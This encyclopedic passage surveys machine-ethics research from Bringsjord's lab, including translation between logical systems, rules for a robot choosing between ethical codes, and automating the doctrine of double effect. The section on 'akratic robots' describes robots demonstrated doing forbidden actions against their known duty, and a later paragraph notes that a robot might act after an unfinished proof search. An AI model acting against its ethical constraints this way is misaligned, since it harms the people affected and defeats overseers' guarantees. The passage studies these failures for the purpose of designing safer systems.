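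Taylor argued that provability is the right test of whether two systems share information, because a statement in one can have consequences in another without having a translation there. Suppose one database records only paternal grandfathers and another only fathers. A prover can combine "Carl is Ann's paternal grandfather" with the axiom that a paternal grandfather is a father's father to conclude that Ann's father is Carl's son, even though the statement doesn't identify Ann's father. A converter that replaces terms one by one would miss this conclusion.

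Two ethical codes could differ in the same way. If one covers only duties to patients and the other covers only expected deaths, they may have no matching terms, even though facts stated in one are relevant to the other. A functor has to assign every formula a counterpart, so it works poorly for such a pair unless designers first enlarge one of the codes.

The thesis also raised a difficulty with structure-preserving mappings. Taylor acknowledged that they can relate ontologies that use different logics. But people write the mappings in a different notation from the ontologies, so justifying a translation requires a human or some special reasoning outside both systems. He preferred "bridging axioms", which link the terms of two systems and which a prover can use as ordinary premises. A reader can then see the translation in the proof. This is a substantial advantage for a robot whose overseers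 must be able to follow its reasoning.

In 2008, Taylor and Bringsjord proposed a general study of "combined logics". They started from the idea that the more a logic can express, the harder it usually is to reason in, so it is useful to combine inferences from several logics. Slate put this into practice between 2008 and 2011 by letting students solve problems in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, with a theorem prover built for first-order logic. The translation turns "necessarily P" into "P is true in every relevant possible world", a first-order statement about worlds. Deontic logicians can treat "it ought to be that P" similarly, taking the relevant worlds to be those where everyone does what they ought. For the standard systems, a modal formula is a theorem exactly when its translation follows from the first-order description of the worlds, so the translation adds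 no unwanted proofs. F does not meet this standard, which shows that useful translations can satisfy stricter conditions than the functor laws.

According to Taylor, this work led to his doctoral research topic, "Fluid Logics", an approach to translating proofs that is based on category theory. But someone still has to prove that a proposed functor satisfies its laws, using a system that can describe both codes, which is a difficulty Taylor raised in 2007.

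That system must be powerful from the start. Licato and Bringsjord, who recommend the chapter as an introduction to the relationships between logics, warn engineers not to expect a machine to generate a more expressive logic spontaneously from a less expressive one. For example, propositional logic cannot express some statements of first-order logic, however its formulas are combined. The designers of a robot that moves between codes must therefore build in the means to represent the most expressive code it might adopt.

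### The guarantee and the choice of code

Mappings between codes do not by themselves strengthen the guarantee in the chapter's title. In the 2006 work by Bringsjord and colleagues, people chose the code, and the proof covered only the robot's action. If the robot changes codes, a functor can supply proofs in the new code, but it does not justify the change. The functor from the ward code to the triage code exists on ordinary days as well as after an earthquake, so its existence cannot be the reason to switch.

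Translation could also strengthen the guarantee by letting the robot consult several codes at once. If the robot acts only when every code permits the action, an error in one code will do less harm, provided that another code forbids what the faulty one allows. The robot needs reliable translations to know that it is applying every code to the same action. But this rule also makes the robot act less often. After the earthquake, the ward code may require a dose that the triage code forbids, and the robot would have to stop and wait for instructions.

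A robot that switches codes needs a rule for choosing between them. In the 2006 hospital example, the rule is to choose a code from which the best outcome provably follows. A robot could apply this rule by repeating the overseers' comparison of codes whenever its circumstances changed. Its designers would rank outcomes in one shared language and translate every code into it, much as the IKRIS teams used their intertheory. The translations would have to avoid adding new proofs about outcomes, or the robot might wrongly conclude that a code secures an outcome. The designers would also need to decide what the robot should do when several codes secure the best outcome, or when none does.

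With such a rule, the robot could prove both that its current code permits an action and that the rule selects this code. For a robot that must change codes unsupervised, this is a stronger guarantee than the 2006 method offers. But the guarantee depends on the ranking, which people still have to supply. An abstract on Taylor's website, for a later chapter with Bringsjord, lists codes that might govern a military robot: a nation's rules of engagement, a utilitarian code, a Kantian one, and a code that people regard as coming from God. A Kantian would object to choosing among these by their outcomes, because Kantians hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. The rule for choosing is therefore itself an ethical commitment, and a proof that the robot followed it will not persuade someone who rejects it.

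The rule would also make false inputs, the weakness Briggs identified, more dangerous. A false statement about one patient may lead a robot with a fixed code to take one wrong action, but if the robot can change codes, a false report of an earthquake could change its duties towards every patient on the ward. Its designers could prevent this by requiring hospital staff to confirm the emergency first.

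## The 2011 book and what followed, to 2026

The contributors to *Machine Ethics* disagreed about whether robots should make ethical decisions at all. The editors, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, hoped that machines eventually would. Others, including Bruce McLaren, were uncomfortable with the idea. Part of the debate went back to the 2005 symposium where Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello presented their method. Steve Torrance, who also wrote for the book, argued at the symposium that only an organic being can be a full ethical agent.

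### The chapter's place in the book

*Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory* is in "Approaches to Machine Ethics", the fourth of the five parts of *Machine Ethics*. Anderson and Anderson class it among the "artificial intelligence approaches", with chapters by McLaren, Marcello Guarini and others. They list their own chapter with the philosophical approaches and have a separate group for psychology and sociology. The artificial intelligence label suits the method of *Piagetian Roboethics* better than its inspiration, which came from a psychologist.

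In the opening chapter, James Moor distinguishes machines programmed to behave well, such as a cash machine that does not cheat, from "explicit ethical agents". An explicit agent works out what to do from an ethical theory, much as a chess program works out a move. A robot that compares ethical codes would also assess the theory itself.

One reason Anderson and Anderson give for wanting explicit agents is that designers can foresee everything a cash machine might do, but not every situation an eldercare robot will meet. Bringsjord and colleagues share this reasoning and conclude that the robot should be able to exchange its code, while the Andersons want it to weigh several duties under a single principle.

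James Gips's essay gives an overview of the approaches in Part IV. Gips compares ethical theories himself instead of asking a robot to do it. As Anderson and Anderson (2011) explain in their *Introduction* to Part IV, he rejects Isaac Asimov's Three Laws as too slavish and looks for a theory that would let robots behave as our equals. One objection to utilitarianism is that it allows a few people to be sacrificed for the happiness of many, and Gips suggests giving more weight to people who are worse off. In the 2006 hospital example, this weighting would change how outcomes are ranked, a task Bringsjord and colleagues leave to human overseers.

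Guarini worked without a stated ethical code. According to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, he used a neural network to address the dispute over whether moral reasoning works from principles or from cases.

### The Andersons' method: learning a principle from cases

Susan Leigh Anderson rejects theories that rest on one absolute duty. She follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one outweighs it. Ross gave no rule for settling conflicts between duties. Anderson thinks a machine could learn such a rule by generalising from people's intuitions about the right answer in particular cases.

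The Andersons criticise a demonstration video in which a robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectures her about her medicine. A better robot would have to weigh the duty to prevent harm against the duty to respect her choices. Suppose she refuses a dose, and ethicists score how much harm the robot would prevent by telling her doctor (h) and how far it would override her wishes (w). The numbers here are only an illustration:

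| Refused dose | h | w | Ethicists' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vitamin | 1 | 1 | Do not tell the doctor |
| A heart drug | 3 | 1 | Tell the doctor |

A learning program could infer either "tell the doctor if h is greater than w" or "tell the doctor if h is at least 2", since both fit the two judgments. These conflict for a drug with h = 2 and w = 3, so the program needs more judged cases, and it may not get ones that distinguish between the two principles.

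This method provides a way to arrive at an ethical code, which Bringsjord's lacks. The two could work together, because a learned principle is an explicit statement that logicians can turn into a formula for a theorem prover to use as a premise. Any mistake in the principle would carry over into the resulting proofs.

Like Bringsjord, the Andersons also want reasoning that people can follow. Susan Leigh Anderson wants a machine to justify its behaviour by stating an acceptable principle in understandable language. She would begin with programs that advise people, and would not let machines act autonomously where people disagree about what is right. Under that rule, the combat robots that Bringsjord and colleagues mention would be among the last machines allowed to act autonomously. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson add that trying to build ethical machines has improved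 their understanding of ethics.

### Fodor's objection to learning new concepts

Bringsjord's lab returned to Piaget in the same year. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that nobody can learn a new concept, which would rule out any machine that develops as Piaget's children do. Licato and Bringsjord set out his argument in order to answer it. In short:

1. To learn a concept, a person forms hypotheses about it and tests them.
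2. A hypothesis about a concept contains that concept.
3. So the person must already be able to think with the concept.
4. So people do not learn concepts by testing hypotheses, and the concepts must be innate.

Licato and Bringsjord reply that children's conceptual structures develop through interaction with other people. A child who has memorised the words "one" to "ten" might guess that counting continues after ten or that it starts again. The child can't tell which is right from the words alone, but parents correct the child's guesses.

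They concede more to Fodor about logic, accepting that either children begin with all the expressive power they will ever have, or the process that develops their thinking has it from the start. This concession weakens the analogy between Piaget's stages and a robot that moves to a richer logic. If engineers have to build in the richest logic anyway, they might as well let the robot use it from the beginning. The lab's later work on ethics largely took this approach.

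### The Piaget-MacGyver Room

Bringsjord and Licato next proposed a test of general intelligence, the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The imaginary room contains a fixed set of ingredients, which the machine knows in advance. The machine counts as generally intelligent if and only if it can pass every test that examiners can construct from those ingredients. The room is named after Piaget and the television hero MacGyver, who improvises gadgets from whatever is at hand.

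The test has no ethical content, but the reasoning that Bringsjord and Licato studied with it resembles the mappings of the 2011 proposal. According to the RAIR Lab's *Analogico-Deductive Reasoning (ADR)* page, a reasoner forms a hypothesis by analogy, then confirms or refutes it by deduction. In 2013 Licato and colleagues applied this method to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, starting from the liar paradox, in which "This sentence is false" produces a contradiction. That sentence suggests by analogy "This sentence is not provable", which leads to Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems.

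An analogy, like a functor, carries structure from one domain to another. Unlike a functor, which must preserve every chain of arrows, an analogy may fail at any point, so the reasoner has to check the result. Analogy may be more useful for a robot facing an unforeseen emergency, since nobody will have proved a functor for it beforehand.

### Robots with weak wills

In 2014 the lab took up robots that know their duty and fail to do it. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, studied akrasia, the philosophers' term for weakness of will. Their definition, which Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduce in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides, has eight conditions. The agent:

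1. believes that it ought to do one action;
2. desires to do another, forbidden action;
3. cannot do both;
4. knows that it cannot do both;
5. has a desire that overrides its belief about its duty;
6. does the forbidden action;
7. does it because of the desire;
8. later believes that it should have done its duty.

Bringsjord and colleagues formalised a purely "intellectual" version of akrasia and demonstrated it on two real robots, which they tempted to violate the principles of just war. They admit that condition 5 is only a mechanical stand-in for the struggle a person feels. The practical danger arises because engineers treat a robot as a fixed base with removable modules, some of which may be neural networks. A module that pursues its own goal could defeat an ethical code that the rest of the robot represents correctly.

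The slides also describe a system for ethical reasoning that the lab designed to work with DIARC, a control system for robots. Bringsjord and colleagues name the 2011 chapter among its roots. It has four layers:

| Layer | How it reasons |
|---|---|
| 1 | Quick, shallow checks for ethically charged situations |
| 2 | Analogy with an earlier ethical decision |
| 3 | Proof in a logic of duty, knowledge and belief |
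| 4 | The same logic with richer "if" statements, such as what would have happened if the robot had acted differently |

The robot starts at the bottom layer and moves up when a layer signals that deeper reasoning is needed or cannot reach a confident answer. This design comes closest, among the lab's later ones, to a robot that moves between logical systems. But the designers fixed the order of the layers, and the robot moves up because a problem is hard, not because its code is wrong. If the ward robot confidently matched an earthquake to an ordinary busy night, it would stop at the second layer and keep to its usual schedule.

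### Automating the doctrine of double effect

The logic in the third layer, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), became the lab's main tool for ethics. It has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do, along with a way of describing events over time. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used it to formalise a principle about actions with both good and bad effects. An action passes if:

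1. it is not forbidden;
2. its net benefit exceeds a set threshold;
3. the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, was too hard to automate.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied the first four conditions to two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a third person in front of it.

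To test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one, a program deletes every premise that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still occurs. Without the third person, the switched trolley still misses the two, so the death is a side effect. In the other case, removing the person leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so the death is a means and the action fails. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this test "far from perfect". For instance, if someone breaks a window with a bat, deleting everything about the blow also deletes the window.

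The program reached the verdicts that the doctrine requires, and no step took much more than a second. But the two cases involved only 39 and 38 formulas, whereas the lab's 2006 estimate for a working robot was four million. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also gave the agent the duty to save the two people instead of having it derive that duty, and they did not account for uncertainty.

The first condition reverses a safeguard of the 2006 method. The earlier robot needed a proof that an action was permissible, so it did nothing if the prover ran out of time. Under the 2017 definition, an action passes this condition if no proof exists that it is forbidden. No program can always establish that, because first-order logic is undecidable and a search for a proof may run forever without showing whether one exists. A robot that acted after an unfinished search could do something forbidden, so its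 designers would have to make it reject the action when the search timed out.

The definition also requires reasoning over a logical system, which was the aim of the 2011 proposal. The definition refers to what the agent's premises prove, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had to state it outside DCEC's own language. A checking program can therefore determine that an action complies even when the agent does not know that it does. To ask whether an agent would comply in every situation, they would have needed statements about all formulas, which their version of DCEC could not express.

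### What became of category theory

The lab's later work on ethics relied more on richer logics than on mappings between logics. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, report that researchers had used DCEC for double effect, akrasia and virtue ethics. The 2017 formalisation contains no categories or functors, and none of the titles from 2016 to 2022 in the RAIR Lab's *Publication List* mentions category theory.

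DCEC makes functors less necessary because its "ought" takes a situation as one of its terms. The ward robot could have one duty to follow the schedule in normal conditions and another to follow triage in a disaster, both written in the same language. This is close to having a single larger code, and it has the same weakness in situations nobody foresaw. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, this form of "ought" also blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic.

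Translation between logics continued in a smaller role, inside the lab's theorem prover, ShadowProver. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe is the owner. If a program translates "knows" into an ordinary first-order relation, it can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premises. ShadowProver avoids this by replacing each statement about knowledge with a simple placeholder before it calls a first-order prover. It then applies the rules for knowledge separately. The designers chose this translation for speed, and the robot does not use it to choose a code.

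Later papers addressed other gaps. The lab published work on ethical reasoning under uncertainty in 2020. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues published their paper on judging testimony, a problem close to the one Briggs had raised.

Outside the lab, *Self-Evolvability for Cognitive Systems* took up the idea of post-formal thinking. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), which comes from research on language models, is closer to the 2011 proposal. It combines a language model with theorem provers to check whether one statement follows from another. Earlier systems of this kind used one fixed logic, which Farjami and colleagues consider a limit on robustness and adaptability. They make the logic a component that can be changed, and embed a range of classical and non-classical logics in a common framework. This applies the idea that a reasoning system should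 not be tied to one logic, but to drawing inferences from text rather than governing a robot.

### Trained models and stronger provers

The most widely used AI systems of 2026 learn how to behave mainly through training, guided by written principles. Anthropic, for example, trains its language model Claude with a published statement of how the model should act and why. Developers judge the result by testing, the kind of evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues contrasted with proof in 2006. Checking such a model for double effect would also be difficult, because the checker needs to know what the model intends and, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out, asking a system means relying on its honesty.

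Finding proofs has become much easier because AI systems can now produce difficult proofs that a computer then checks. These systems could make richer ethical codes practical and help engineers prove that a translation between two codes preserves what it should. They could also search a code for contradictions before anyone installs it in a robot. But no prover can show that a robot's premises about its surroundings are true or that its ethical code is good.
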